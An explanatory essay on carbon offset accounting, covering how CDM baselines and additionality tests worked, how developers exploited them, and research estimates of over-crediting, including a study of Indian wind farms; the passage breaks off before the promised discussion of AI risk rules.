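# Additionality tests and inflated baselines in carbon offsets, and what they predict for AI risk rules

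## How a carbon credit is calculated

A carbon offset credit is a certificate that a project has kept one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect, out of the atmosphere. A wind farm can earn credits by displacing coal power, a chemical plant by destroying a waste gas, and a landowner by keeping a forest standing. The project's owner sells the credits to buyers, who count them against their own emissions, either to meet a legal limit or to support a public claim about their climate record.

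Each credit is calculated by comparing a project's emissions with what emissions would have been without the project. An auditor can check the project's emissions against meters and fuel bills, but the emissions without it can only be estimated, because they never happened. This estimate is called the baseline, and most problems with offsets start with it.

### The Clean Development Mechanism

The largest offset programme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), grew out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing countries. Each country with a limit received a quota of tonnes, its "assigned amount", for a set period (2008 to 2012, then 2013 to 2020). The CDM let these countries meet part of their obligation with reductions from projects in countries without limits. Under the accounting rules of the UNFCCC, the United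 Nations climate convention to which Kyoto belongs, a country with a limit can add the credits it acquires to its quota.

The economic case for offsets is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but cutting it costs much less in some places than in others. A firm facing expensive cuts at home can instead pay for a project that makes cheaper cuts abroad. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) stress in *Paying to pollute* that this trade leaves the world's total emissions unchanged only if the project would not have happened without the payment.

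The CDM's unit is the certified emission reduction (CER), equal to one tonne. A ten-member Executive Board supervises the system under the UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism*, the rulebook that the Kyoto countries adopted. Those countries elect the Board's members, who must not have a financial interest in any project or auditor.

The CDM is now closing. A copy of the UNFCCC's *Clean Development Mechanism (CDM)* home page from August 2026 listed 7,817 registered projects, 350 "programmes of activities" (umbrella registrations that can each cover many projects) and about 2.47 billion CERs issued. Most of those credits are old. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2025) records about 383 million issued in the year to August 2013 and 6 million in the eleven months to July 2025. Project owners could request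 new credits until 30 June 2026, and the registry stops processing transactions at the end of 2026. Some projects are moving to a successor mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement.

### The voluntary registries

Outside the treaty, private organisations issue credits, mostly to companies that want to offset emissions they are not legally required to cut. Verra and Gold Standard, two that appear throughout the research on offsets, are non-profits that publish rules, list projects and keep the accounts used to transfer credits. According to the trade site OneStop ESG, Verra's registry lists nearly 6,000 projects, from drafts to full registrations, and 1.4 billion credits. Gold Standard reports 4,464 projects. It issued 81 million credits in 2025, and buyers retired 37 million, meaning that nobody can use them again.

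*Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions and Hits Record $107 Billion*, a trade-press summary of the World Bank's yearly survey, reports that public and private crediting schemes issued 432 million credits in 2025, with about 70% coming from independent registries such as these two. Most credits sold for between $1 and $14, while those that international airlines may use to meet their obligations sold for $15 to $22. The market is small in dollar terms. Stone, in *State of Carbon Credits 2025*, reports an estimate by the data firm Sylvera of just over $1 billion for the year, compared with the $107 billion that governments raised from carbon taxes and emissions permits. The market is also oversupplied. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* puts the stock of unretired credits at almost a billion tonnes in 2024.

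### The formula

The arithmetic fits on one line:

**credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage**

Leakage is the change in emissions that a project causes outside its own boundary. Suppose a factory replaces an inefficient boiler, claims the emissions saving, and sells the old boiler to a neighbour who runs it for another ten years. Some of the emissions have only moved next door, so the formula should subtract them from the saving.

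Most renewable projects in the CDM calculate their baseline by multiplying the electricity they generate by an emissions factor, usually the average carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of the power plants on the same regional grid (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2021, *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*). For example, a hypothetical wind farm that generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour has a baseline of 90,000 tonnes. Its turbines burn no fuel, so if there is no leakage it earns 90,000 credits a year. This calculation assumes that each unit of wind power replaces a unit of average grid power. If another company would have built a wind farm on the same site anyway, the true baseline is close to zero, but no one could tell this from the electricity meter.

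Wind is one of the easier cases. Under the CDM rules a project could draw its baseline from any of three starting points:

- actual or historical emissions;
- the emissions of whatever technology would make economic sense, given the barriers to investment;
- the average emissions of similar recent projects, counting only those among the top 20% of performers.

The developer chose the approach it considered most appropriate and justified the choice. For the owner of an old, dirty plant, the first approach will usually give a higher baseline than the third. The baseline could also be higher than current emissions if the host country's circumstances pointed to growth. That is a reasonable allowance for a poor country with a growing economy, but it let a project earn credits while its emissions rose.

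The rules called for conservative assumptions and an allowance for uncertainty, but they also fixed baselines for long periods. A developer could choose a single ten-year crediting period or a seven-year period that could be renewed twice, with the baseline reassessed at each renewal. If the Board tightened a methodology (the approved rulebook by which a type of project calculates its baseline and credits), the change applied only to projects registered afterwards. A project with a generous baseline could therefore keep earning credits for years after the Board had recognised the problem.

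### Who does what

The developer of a CDM project first picked an approved methodology or proposed a new one. Developers proposed many of the methodologies for use in their own projects, but the Board had to approve each one and could also revise them on its own initiative. The developer then applied the methodology to the project and recorded the resulting baseline in a project design document.

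An auditor called a validator then checked the project against the methodology. The Board accredited validators (28 remained in July 2025), but the developer chose and hired one. The host country approved the project in writing, and the validator asked the Board to register it. Registration became final after eight weeks unless one of the countries involved or at least three Board members requested a review.

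Once the project was running, the developer monitored its emissions and again hired an auditor, normally a different firm from the one that had done the validation, to verify the reductions. The auditor's certificate counted as a request to issue credits. A Board review could start only within the next 15 days and could cover only fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the auditor, so it could not stop credits that an auditor had verified honestly and competently under a methodology that was too generous.

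Project developers gained from a high baseline, yet they proposed the baseline themselves and hired the auditors who checked it. The drafters of the rules saw this danger, so they required auditors to show that they had no conflict of interest and let the Board spot-check them. If the Board suspended an auditor and found that its deficient work had led to excess credits, the auditor had to buy and cancel an equal number within 30 days. The most useful safeguard may have been the rule that developers could not treat the information behind an additionality claim or a baseline as confidential. Much of the later research on the CDM depends on those public files.

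The voluntary market divides the work in much the same way, but the registry takes the Board's role. There too, a developer usually hires its own auditor. Verra reviews the auditors' work and publishes how each performs.

### Additionality and the baseline are separate claims

A project is additional if its owner would not have gone ahead without the revenue from credits, so additionality is a yes-or-no question. The baseline is the number of tonnes of greenhouse gas that would have entered the atmosphere if the project had not existed.

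Additionality and the baseline are easy to confuse, especially under the definition used by the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Under the UNFCCC rules, a project is additional if emissions fall below what they would have been without it, which means that the true baseline is higher than the project's emissions. In practice, the CDM's Executive Board mostly looked at the investment decision and rejected projects that appeared profitable without credits.

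A project can pass the additionality test honestly and still earn too many credits. Suppose a steelworks installs a heat-recovery unit only because credits will pay for it, which makes the project additional. The developer calculates the baseline as if the old boilers would have run at full capacity for the next ten years, but the owner had planned to retire half of them in the third year. The credits for the later years therefore include tonnes that the boilers would never have emitted. Issuing credits for more tonnes than a project actually reduced is called over-crediting, whatever the cause.

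A non-additional project, one that would have gone ahead anyway, is the extreme case. Its true baseline is its own emissions, so it should earn no credits, however carefully the developer followed the methodology. A perfect additionality test would catch every project of this kind, but it would not prevent a case like the steelworks.

### A worked example

Most of the early demand for CERs came from firms under a cap. According to Scoop's *Clean Development Mechanism Passes New Milestone*, the largest source up to 2012 was the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which limits emissions from power stations and heavy industry. For example, a factory with a cap of 100 tonnes could buy 20 credits and emit 120 tonnes.

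The credits come from a project in a country without a cap. The project claims a baseline of 50 tonnes, emits 30 and causes no leakage, so it receives 20 credits. Together the factory and the project emit 150 tonnes. Whether the trade did any harm depends on what they would have emitted without it, which is the factory's 100 tonnes plus the project's true baseline.

| True baseline | Total without the trade | Total with the trade | Tonnes the trade adds |
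|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the claim is right) | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 35 (additional, but over-credited) | 135 | 150 | 15 |
| 30 (would have happened anyway) | 130 | 150 | 20 |

The third column is the same in every row. An inspector with perfect instruments at both sites would record 120 tonnes and 30 tonnes in every case, so could not tell a sound credit from a worthless one.

In general, let K be the factory's cap, B the baseline the project claims, T the true baseline, P the project's emissions and L its leakage. With the trade, the factory emits its cap plus its credits, K + (B − P − L), and the project adds P + L, for a total of K + B. Without the trade, the total is K + T. The trade therefore adds B − T tonnes, which is exactly the error in the baseline. P and L cancel if the auditors measure them correctly, so better monitoring of the project does not correct an error in the baseline.

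A baseline can also be set too low. If the true baseline were 60, the same trade would lower total emissions by 10 tonnes. If overestimates and underestimates balanced out and projects joined regardless of these errors, the total credited across a large market might be roughly right even though individual credits were wrong.

The example assumes that the factory's cap binds and that the factory uses every credit it buys. An unused credit does not let anyone emit more, even if its baseline is inflated, and not all credits have been used. According to the UNFCCC's *Matters relating to the clean development mechanism* (2025), countries had retired or cancelled about 1,428 million of the 2,457 million CERs issued by November 2025. Holders had voluntarily cancelled another 192 million in the CDM's own registry, and the remaining 837 million or so were still in accounts.

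### Why a false offset costs more than a wasted subsidy

To a developer, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) looked like any other subsidy, because building a wind farm earned them something worth money. Governments often waste subsidies on people who would have bought the electric car or insulated the loft anyway, and economists have long studied how to measure that waste. The CDM differed from these subsidies in where the money came from and what the payer got for it.

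Suppose a government pays $10 a tonne for the 20 tonnes claimed in the last row of the table. The project would have gone ahead anyway, so taxpayers spend $200 without reducing emissions. The factory must still stay within 100 tonnes, and the total is 130. If the factory instead buys the same 20 tonnes as credits, the project's owner still receives $200, but the factory may emit 20 tonnes more, and the total is 150. Calel and colleagues point out that misallocating an ordinary subsidy creates an inefficient transfer, while misallocating an offset also enables an increase in global emissions.

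A finance ministry that gets nothing for its money has at least some reason to investigate, but a factory that buys a false credit still gets what it paid for, because the credit satisfies the regulator whether or not the emissions cut behind it was real. Chen and colleagues estimate the gains from trade in credits from the CDM's Chinese manufacturing projects at $7 a ton for sellers and $14 a ton for European buyers. The loss falls on people outside the deal, who have no say in the baseline.

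In the voluntary market, the effect of a false credit on emissions depends on what the buyer would have done without it. Voluntary buyers accounted for 82% of the credits retired in 2025, and most of them have no emissions cap. If a company would have emitted the same amount without credits, a false credit wastes its money and misleads its customers but adds nothing to the atmosphere. If the company bought false credits in place of cuts it would otherwise have made, emissions are higher by the amount of those cuts, as in the example of the capped factory.

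## The tests a project had to pass in the Clean Development Mechanism

Most large CDM projects proved they were additional by following the UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012), which the Executive Board wrote. The Board adopted the first version in October 2004. The latest, version 7.0.0, dates from November 2012, and the UNFCCC website still listed it as active in February 2026.

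The procedure has five steps, numbered 0 to 4, but few developers need all of them. A project that is the first of its kind in its country passes at Step 0 and skips the rest. Otherwise, the developer lists the legal alternatives to the project (Step 1), then shows either that the project would not be profitable enough without credits (Step 2) or that some other barrier would have stopped it (Step 3). The developer must then show that similar projects are not already common (Step 4). The procedure used to include a rule on whether the developer had credits in mind from the start, but that rule is now in a separate standard. Small projects follow simpler rules and skip Step 4.

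### Prior consideration

The Board requires developers to show that they were already counting on carbon credits when they decided to invest, because a company that first hears of credits after building its wind farm did not build it for the credits. For projects that started before August 2008, developers could use board minutes, contracts with consultants or letters to possible buyers as evidence. For later projects, the developer has to notify the host government and the UNFCCC secretariat within 180 days of the project's start.

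The early version of the rule worked badly. In *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?*, a report for the conservation group WWF, Schneider (2007) examined 93 projects picked at random from the 768 that the Board had registered by July 2007. Among those that claimed credits for a period before their validation, only 36% provided the required evidence. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a larger review for the European Commission led by the German research institute Öko-Institut, cites reports that some early developers had backdated their paperwork. It finds little wrong with the newer notification rule except that 180 days is too long, because construction can be well advanced by then. It recommends 30 days instead.

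Even a perfect version of this test would remove only companies that had never thought about credits, because a company that planned to build anyway can also send in the form.

### First of its kind, and the legal alternatives

Under Step 0, a project is the first of its kind if nobody else in the country makes the same product with the same technology. The developer must also accept a single crediting period of no more than ten years. The test makes some sense because pioneers often face costs and risks that later entrants avoid, but a project can be first for other reasons. Cames and colleagues point out that the first aluminium plant in a country would qualify even if it used the industry's ordinary technology. In Schneider's sample, 14% of projects claimed to be the first of their kind, and some developers described their technology so narrowly that many similar plants already running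 did not count. The Board tightened the definition in 2011.

Step 1 requires the developer to list realistic alternatives, including the project itself without credits and, where possible, carrying on as before. Which alternatives are realistic depends on the investor. An independent wind company need not consider building a coal plant, but a public utility might have to. The developer then removes any alternative that would break the law. If only the project is left, and companies generally obey the law in question, the project is not additional.

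Suppose a country requires landfill operators to burn off their methane. If they comply, a project to burn methane fails at this step. But if most operators ignore the law and the authorities let them, the developer can keep "release the methane" on the list, and the project can still qualify. This rewards weak enforcement, but without the project the methane probably would have been released.

The step catches projects that the law already requires. These are a small part of the problem, because no law requires most wind farms or boiler replacements. Developers also often skipped the step. *Additionality determination of Indian CDM projects* (Michaelowa and Purohit, 2007) reviewed 52 Indian projects registered by May 2006 and found that developers had identified alternatives for only half of them.

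### Investment analysis

Step 2 became the main test. More than three-quarters of all projects used it, including more than 90% of renewable energy projects, according to a count that Cames and colleagues cite. The test has three versions.

The simplest and most convincing version of the investment test is for projects that earn nothing except credits, such as capturing nitrous oxide at a chemical plant or burning landfill methane without generating power. Unless the law requires the project, the owner has little reason to pay for it without credits, so the developer only has to show that a cheaper alternative exists.

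If a project sells something besides carbon credits, the developer must compare its return with the returns on its alternatives or with a benchmark, the minimum return an investor would accept. The usual measure of return is the internal rate of return, roughly the yearly percentage that a project earns on the money invested in it. The benchmark method is by far the most common. The developer may derive the benchmark from government bond rates plus a risk premium, from the cost of loans and equity, or from an official rate. A company may use its own internal benchmark only in special cases, and only if it has applied the same benchmark to similar projects before.

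For example, a hypothetical wind farm costs $100 million to build and runs for 20 years. Each year it generates 200,000 megawatt-hours, sells them at $75 each for $15 million, and spends $2.45 million on operation. The remaining $12.55 million a year amounts to a return of 11%. The benchmark is 12%, so on paper no one would build the farm. On a grid that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it also earns 180,000 credits a year. At $7 each, these bring in another $1.26 million a year and raise the return to 12.5%. The farm passes the test because it meets the benchmark only with the credits.

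Now suppose that one of the developer's figures was slightly pessimistic.

| Assumption | Return without credits | Result against the 12% benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 11.0% | Additional |
| Output 6% higher | 12.1% | Not additional |
| Tariff 6% higher | 12.1% | Not additional |
| Construction cost 7% lower | 12.1% | Not additional |
| Output and tariff each 2% higher, construction cost 2% lower | just over 12.0% | Not additional |

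If a developer privately expects the figures in any of the last four rows, the project should fail. To pass, the developer only has to submit the figures in the first row instead. Wind speeds and construction bids vary by more than a few percent, so a validator has no particular reason to object to those figures.

To guard against this, the tool requires the developer to show that the result holds up under reasonable changes in the important assumptions. The invented wind farm would fail this test if it were applied strictly, because raising its output by 10% lifts the return to 12.8%. Cames and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 projects and found that nearly all the developers argued that changes of even 10% were implausible, and none tested changing two assumptions at once.

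Developers know far more about their projects than anyone who checks them. According to Cames and colleagues, Barbara Haya studied the CDM's power projects in India and found that some developers had given their banks different figures from those they gave the Board. Developers had to convince the bank that a project would make money and the Board that it would not. The CDM did not require them to declare that their figures were true, although some voluntary registries did.

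The paperwork improved over time. When Schneider looked at projects from the first years, about 30% of investment analyses gave little more than the result. In the later sample, more than 80% gave detailed data, and in more than 80% of their reports, validators confirmed that someone had checked at least some of the important figures. Outsiders could now repeat the arithmetic, but they still could not know whether the developer would have used the same numbers if no credits had been at stake.

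#### Returns that land just above the benchmark

Nearly all wind projects in China used the same benchmark, an 8% return taken from a government document of 2002–03. Cames and colleagues plotted the returns these projects reported. Most claimed 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them. With credits, a large number of projects were just above 8% and very few were just below it.

Some of this could be innocent, since a project that falls short even with credits may never be built or submitted. But the credit prices that developers assumed suggest that some chose a price that would bring their project up to the benchmark. About 70 of the weaker Chinese projects, with returns of 4% to 6% before credits, reached the benchmark by assuming credit prices of up to €17, when the median across all registered projects was €10. At €10, many of them would have missed it. Over half of the Vietnamese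 hydropower projects in the same analysis also needed a price above €10. The high prices appear mainly in projects that needed them to reach the benchmark. Developers as a group were not unusually optimistic, since their median price followed the market and then the analysts' forecasts.

These developers did more than the rules required. Early versions of the tool contained a final step on the impact of the CDM, which many developers thought required them to show that credits made the project attractive. The Board dropped that step in 2007, and since then a project has only had to look unattractive without credits. Schneider gives the example of a project that needs a return of 10% but earns 2% without credits and 3% with them. It passes, although the credits cannot be the reason anyone built it.

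#### How much difference the credits make

The investment test is less reliable when the gap it has to detect is small. The averages below, which Cames and colleagues compiled from developers' own documents, are based on assumed credit prices of around €12.

| Project type | Average return without credits | Average return with credits |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Wind | 7.1% | 9.7% |
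| Hydropower | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| Landfill gas | 2.5% | 18.0% |
| Coal mine methane | 2.1% | 29.5% |

Credits turn a coal mine project from a very bad investment into a very good one, an effect larger than any plausible error in the assumptions. For a solar or wind farm, the credits matter about as much as a modest error in expected output, so the test mostly measures noise. Energy efficiency projects have a similar problem. At 2010 prices, a project that burned less natural gas saved about $150 of fuel for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided, many times what the credit was worth.

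### Chinese wind farms and a tariff set by the state

In the invented example, the developer simply reports the electricity price. In China the state set the price, so it could also decide whether a wind farm was additional. The invented farm earns 11% and qualifies at a tariff of $75, but at $80 the same farm would earn 12.2% and be ineligible.

In 2009 the Board began to suspect that Chinese authorities were keeping wind tariffs low so that projects would qualify for credits, and it refused to register some wind farms. Neither side could easily have proved its case. Turbines were getting cheaper, which is a good reason for a government to lower the tariff. To know whether the wind farms were additional, the Board would have needed to know what tariff the officials would have set if the CDM had never existed. If it was $80, the projects were profitable without credits and their credits were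 false, but if it was $75, the projects may well have needed the credits.

Gang He and Richard Morse examined the dispute in 2010 and argued, according to Cames and colleagues' summary, that a test of market profitability does not suit a sector where decisions are not made on market grounds. Governments build power stations for energy security, jobs and political reasons, and accept returns that a private investor would turn down. Haya and Parekh argued similarly that governments had subsidised and built large dams for decades before the CDM, so a low projected return is a poor guide to whether a dam would go ahead.

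A general rule on subsidies does not solve the problem. If the calculation includes a government's support for wind power, generous support makes the country's own projects ineligible, which gives the government a reason to offer less. If it leaves the support out, projects that exist because of the subsidy can earn credits. Cames and colleagues consider this dilemma inherent in any international crediting scheme. In 2009 China introduced a national wind tariff with four rates, from 0.51 to 0.61 yuan per kilowatt-hour, depending on how windy a region was. A published national rate makes it harder to adjust the price for a single project, but no one can say what the rate would have been without the CDM.

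### A project that credits bring forward by three years

The investment test judges a project by conditions on the day of the decision. Suppose the invented wind farm really does earn 11% today, but will cost 7% less to build in three years. The third row of changes in the earlier table shows that it would then clear the benchmark without credits. In that case, the credits only bring the wind farm forward by three years.

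A developer who reports all of this honestly still passes, because the project is unprofitable now. Over a ten-year crediting period, the project earns 1.8 million credits. But the wind farm would have existed after three years anyway, so the project reduces emissions by at most three years' worth, or 540,000 tonnes. With a seven-year period renewed twice, the developer could claim 3.78 million credits.

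The obvious time to catch this was at renewal, but the Board decided that developers then had to update only the emissions figures. They did not have to show again that the project was additional or that the original "without the project" scenario still held. Cames and colleagues give the example of a gas power station whose owner uses credits to pay for a more efficient design. If, seven years later, the conversion has become cheap enough to pay for itself, the project still earns credits as though the old design would have kept running. The problem is less serious where the alternative was itself a large new investment. For example, a factory that would have bought a new coal boiler would probably have kept it until it wore out.

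### Barrier analysis

Some profitable investments never happen because, for example, nobody nearby can maintain the equipment or no bank will lend in that country. Step 3 covers these cases. The developer identifies barriers that would prevent the project and shows that at least one alternative does not face them. Credits must also help overcome the barriers, or the project is not additional. The developer has to document all this, and anecdotes alone are not enough.

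The barrier test is a reasonable idea, but almost every investment faces barriers of some kind. In Schneider's sample, 74% of projects used the test. Of those, 43% did not explain why their barriers would have stopped the project, and 43% offered no evidence that the main barriers existed. Developers cited exchange rate risk, the risk of storing rice husks and, in some cases, management's unwillingness to invest. One developer's main barrier was that the project would not happen without credits, which is what the test was supposed to establish. Validators assessed each barrier in detail in only 6% of their reports on these projects. *Assessing the additionality of CDM projects* (2009), Schneider's journal article on the same 93 projects, concludes that the tools needed substantial improvement.

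A harder case is a barrier that is real but would not have stopped the project. Suppose a wind farm is in a region with severe sandstorms, which will damage the blades and raise repair costs. The developer can use weather records to prove that the storms occur. But if the farm would still make a good profit after repairs, the storms would not have stopped it. If they would have, the developer ought to explain how the extra revenue from credits makes the project viable despite them. For early small projects, 71% of developers who used the barrier test did not explain how credits helped, and for large projects the figure was 39%.

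The Board fixed much of this. From late 2009, its guidelines required developers to put a cost on any barrier that money could overcome and include it in the investment analysis. Developers who cited sandstorms, for example, had to count the cost of repairs, and a validator could check whether that cost made the project unprofitable. Before 2010, about 24% of registered projects relied on barriers without an investment analysis, compared with 1% or 2% afterwards. Cames and colleagues regard this as a good example of a regulator noticing a flaw and correcting it, though the change also put more weight on the investment test, which has all the weaknesses described above.

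### Common practice

Step 4 relies much less on the developer's private knowledge. If many companies already build this kind of plant without credits, it is hard to believe the next one needs them. The UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015) turns this idea into a calculation.

The developer first finds similar plants in the country whose capacity is within 50% of the project's own, above or below. For a wind farm these are other wind farms. The developer then removes every plant that is in the CDM or applying to join it. The number left is *N*<sub>all</sub>. Of these, the developer counts the plants whose technology is "different", and this number is *N*<sub>diff</sub>. The share of plants using the same technology as the project is then

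**F = 1 − N<sub>diff</sub> / N<sub>all</sub>**

The project is common practice, and therefore not additional, if both F is greater than 0.2 and N<sub>all</sub> − N<sub>diff</sub> is greater than 3.

Two wind farms with the same engineering still count as "different" technologies if they faced different subsidies, policies or regulations when their owners decided to invest, or if their unit costs differ by at least 20%. The cost difference can be in either direction, so the developer of a cheaper wind farm can call an older, more expensive one "different", even though the cheaper project should need less help.

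Suppose a country has 40 wind farms of about the right size, and 34 of them are in the CDM. The test excludes those 34, leaving six. The developer of a 41st wind farm shows that three of the six received a subsidy that has since ended, so N<sub>diff</sub> is 3 and F is 0.5. This is far above the 0.2 threshold, but the new wind farm is not common practice because only three plants count as the same, and the rule requires more than three. If the developer had to count the CDM projects and they were otherwise comparable, F would be 37/40, or more than 0.9.

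Leaving CDM projects out of the comparison makes sense only if they all needed credits, because then they are not evidence of what companies build without credits. Whether earlier projects did need them is in doubt. If everyone in a sector applies for credits, no technology there can ever count as common practice, however profitable it becomes. This was not rare. Of 30 projects that Cames and colleagues sampled for this test, only three identified any similar plant outside the CDM.

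Developers also had leeway in choosing the area for comparison. The tool calls for a comparison across the whole country unless the developer can justify a smaller area. In the same sample, 24 of the 30 developers chose a smaller area, usually a province or state, including all the wind farm developers in China and India. Most said that tariffs and other conditions differed between provinces. But wind tariffs differed mainly because some places are windier, and the support scheme itself was national. In nine of the 30 cases, the validator simply repeated the developer's claims.

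A fixed threshold also suits some industries better than others. In an industry with two technologies, both will easily exceed 20%, but where there are many, an ordinary one may never reach that share. Hydropower might supply 5% of a country's electricity because dams are uneconomic, or because the country has already dammed every suitable river. In the second case a new dam is normal, but the small share makes it look rare.

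The Board was still reconsidering the figure near the end of the CDM's life. The UNFCCC's *Definitions of market penetration metrics and thresholds for additionality demonstration* (2022) records that the Board had asked its experts to explore a threshold as low as 2.5%. Many reform proposals also center on tests that use market data and lists of automatically approved technologies.

### Estimates of how many projects passed wrongly

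The reviews assessed whether the evidence in the project files was convincing and, in some cases, whether credits could plausibly have made a difference to the project. None could observe what would have happened without the credits.

Michaelowa and Purohit looked closely at 19 of their 52 Indian projects. About a third used independent data, and about a fifth provided a common practice analysis in enough detail. In two detailed case studies, they considered projects by JSW Steel and Bajaj Auto clearly non-additional, but the Board rejected only the one from Bajaj Auto, which had described its project as attractive without credits. They concluded that how a developer presented the information decided the outcome.

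Schneider went further and estimated that additionality was "unlikely or questionable" for roughly 40% of registered projects, which were expected to supply about 20% of the credits. His random sample strengthens the estimate, but the estimate still depends on a judgement about each category of project. He also cites a survey of people familiar with the market, in which 71% agreed that many CDM projects would have gone ahead without registration. The survey measured only opinion, but the result is striking because the respondents had little reason to criticise the market.

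The most widely quoted figure is much higher. Cames and colleagues concluded that 85% of the projects they covered, and 73% of the credits these could supply from 2013 to 2020, had a low likelihood of being both additional and free of overestimation. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits had a high likelihood. The study rated whole types of project and then counted the projects in each type, so it does not show that 85% of projects were individually false. Wind and hydropower made up about nine-tenths of the low-rated projects, so the 85% depends largely on how the study rated those two types. If a third of wind farms did need their credits, the study's method would not show it. The rating also combines additionality with errors in the baseline, and Cames and colleagues describe any estimate of this kind as rough. The study is also not a fully independent check on Schneider, who worked at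 the same institute and reviewed it.

The difference between 40% and 85% reflects a change in the mix of projects and does not mean that validators became more careless. In 2007, about two-thirds of the credits came from projects with no income besides credits, the kind for which the investment test works well. For 2013 to 2020, the share was less than a quarter, because many wind farms and dams had joined.

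### How often the Board said no

The CDM's screening did reject some projects. By October 2007 the Board had registered 803 projects and rejected 36, or 4.3% of the total. Validators had already approved all of these projects, so the figures leave out any that validators turned away or that developers never submitted because they expected to fail.

The Board also became much stricter. In 2004 and 2005 its members read the files themselves, with almost no staff, and rejected very few requests. In 2006 it set up a team to assess each request, and in 2007 the UNFCCC secretariat began to assess them as well. In the first part of 2007, the Board reviewed about 18% of requests and rejected about half of those. Schneider thinks it unlikely that projects had got worse, so the rise in rejections probably reflects closer scrutiny.

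This is good evidence that the Board was willing to refuse projects, but weaker evidence that it refused the right ones. Some rejections had nothing to do with additionality. Several projects had started before 2000, the earliest date allowed, and their validators had missed this. The Board was also inconsistent, registering several projects that mixed more additives into cement and later rejecting many similar ones.

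The validators had reasons to be lenient. Competition had pushed the price of validating a large project, including the site visit, down to between €6,000 and €15,000, enough to pay for only a few days of work. At least one validator's contracts made the final payment due only if the Board registered the project. One developer told Schneider that two validators had raised concerns about a project and declined it before a third approved it. When the Board spot-checked three validators in 2006, it found serious failings at all of them and ordered corrections, but suspended none.

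### The two errors

Even when everyone is honest, an additionality test can pass a project that would have happened anyway or fail one that needed the credits. For example, a consultant looking for CDM opportunities might show a factory's managers a profitable way to save energy that they would never have noticed themselves. The saving happened because of the CDM, but the project fails the investment test because it is profitable. In another of Schneider's examples, a developer with poor credit can build a gas power station only with the help of the CDM. The developer passes honestly, but if gas power is generally profitable in that country, someone else might have built a station nearby, so the project may not reduce emissions below what they would have been without the CDM.

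A stricter test passes fewer projects that are not additional, but it also rejects more of the additional ones. Suppose a lenient test passes 90% of additional projects and 60% of the others, while a strict test passes 60% of additional projects and 20% of the others.

| Test and applicants | Additional projects passed | Non-additional projects passed | Non-additional share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
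| Lenient, 50 of 100 applicants additional | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Strict, 50 of 100 applicants additional | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Strict, 20 of 100 applicants additional | 12 | 16 | 57% |

With the same applicants, the strict test cuts the false passes from 30 to 10, but it also rejects 20 projects that were additional, up from 5. In the last row, the strict test rejects 72 of the 100 applicants, yet more than half of its passes are still false because so few of the applicants were additional. A rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of quality. The CDM's overall record could also get worse while its rules improved, if a smaller share of its applicants were additional.

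Only better information lets a test both pass fewer projects that would have gone ahead without credits and reject fewer that need them. Credits have such a large effect on coal mine methane projects that a strict test can still pass nearly every project that needs them. Their effect on wind farms is small, so moving the threshold mostly trades one error for the other.

Wrongly passing a project does more harm to the climate than wrongly failing one. Each false credit that a capped factory uses adds a tonne to total emissions. When the Board fails a genuine project, the project does not happen, but the factory does not receive the credits either, so it has to cut its own emissions or buy credits elsewhere. Total emissions stay where they would have been under the cap. The loss is financial, because the factory misses a cheaper reduction and the host country loses an investment. If the aim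 is to protect the climate, this argues for a strict test. However, according to Cames and colleagues, most of the later changes to the CDM simplified the requirements so that fewer genuine projects would fail, and did little about the false ones that passed.

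## How much of the credited reduction was real

To estimate how many credits were false, researchers need evidence from outside the project files of what the owners would have done without credits. Two studies supply many of the figures people now quote. One compares Indian wind farms that received credits with others that did not. The other combines estimates for six types of project into a single figure covering almost a billion credits.

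### Comparing wind farms with and without credits

Calel and colleagues judged additionality without relying on developers' own estimates of a project's return. They looked for pairs of Indian wind farms from the same state and year, one with credits and one without. If the farm without credits was smaller, less windy and further from the grid, it was the worse investment. Its owner built it anyway, so the better farm would very likely have gone ahead without credits too.

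For example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with CDM support opened in 2011 at Jangi, in the state of Gujarat. The same year, a 7.5-megawatt wind farm opened without credits ten miles away at Surajbari. Its expected output per megawatt was about 5% lower, and it was three miles further from the nearest substation. If Surajbari was expected to make enough profit to be worth building without credits, then Jangi, with its larger size and better site, probably was too.

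1. Surajbari went ahead without credits, so V(Surajbari) ≥ R.
2. Jangi was better in every respect that matters, so V(Jangi) ≥ V(Surajbari).
3. Therefore V(Jangi) ≥ R, and Jangi would have gone ahead without credits.

We only need to know which farm ranks higher, not V or R. Calel and colleagues call a farm like Jangi "blatantly inframarginal", meaning blatantly non-additional.

The second step depends on how wind farms in India made money. Each state set a standard price for wind power, so farms from the same state and year earned the same amount per unit of electricity. Planning costs were about the same for large and small farms, so large farms cost less per megawatt. Windier sites produced more electricity to sell, while longer grid connections cost more to build and lost more electricity.

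Calel and colleagues applied the method to 1,346 wind farms that opened between 1992 and 2013, of which the CDM had registered 476. They located each farm by village, estimated its wind from hourly weather data and measured its distance to the grid. They assumed the same model of turbine everywhere, so that choosing a bad turbine would not make a developer look more deserving.

Of the 476 registered farms, 257 (54%) were blatantly non-additional. These farms accounted for about 27 million credits, or 52% of those approved for Indian wind. About half the farms had no record of how many credits they received, so the researchers estimated the number from each farm's size. Counting the missing credits as zero gives almost the same share, 21 million out of 41 million. Some later work, including *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon credits* by Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues,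 still quotes slightly different counts from a 2021 draft.

### Why the true share is probably higher

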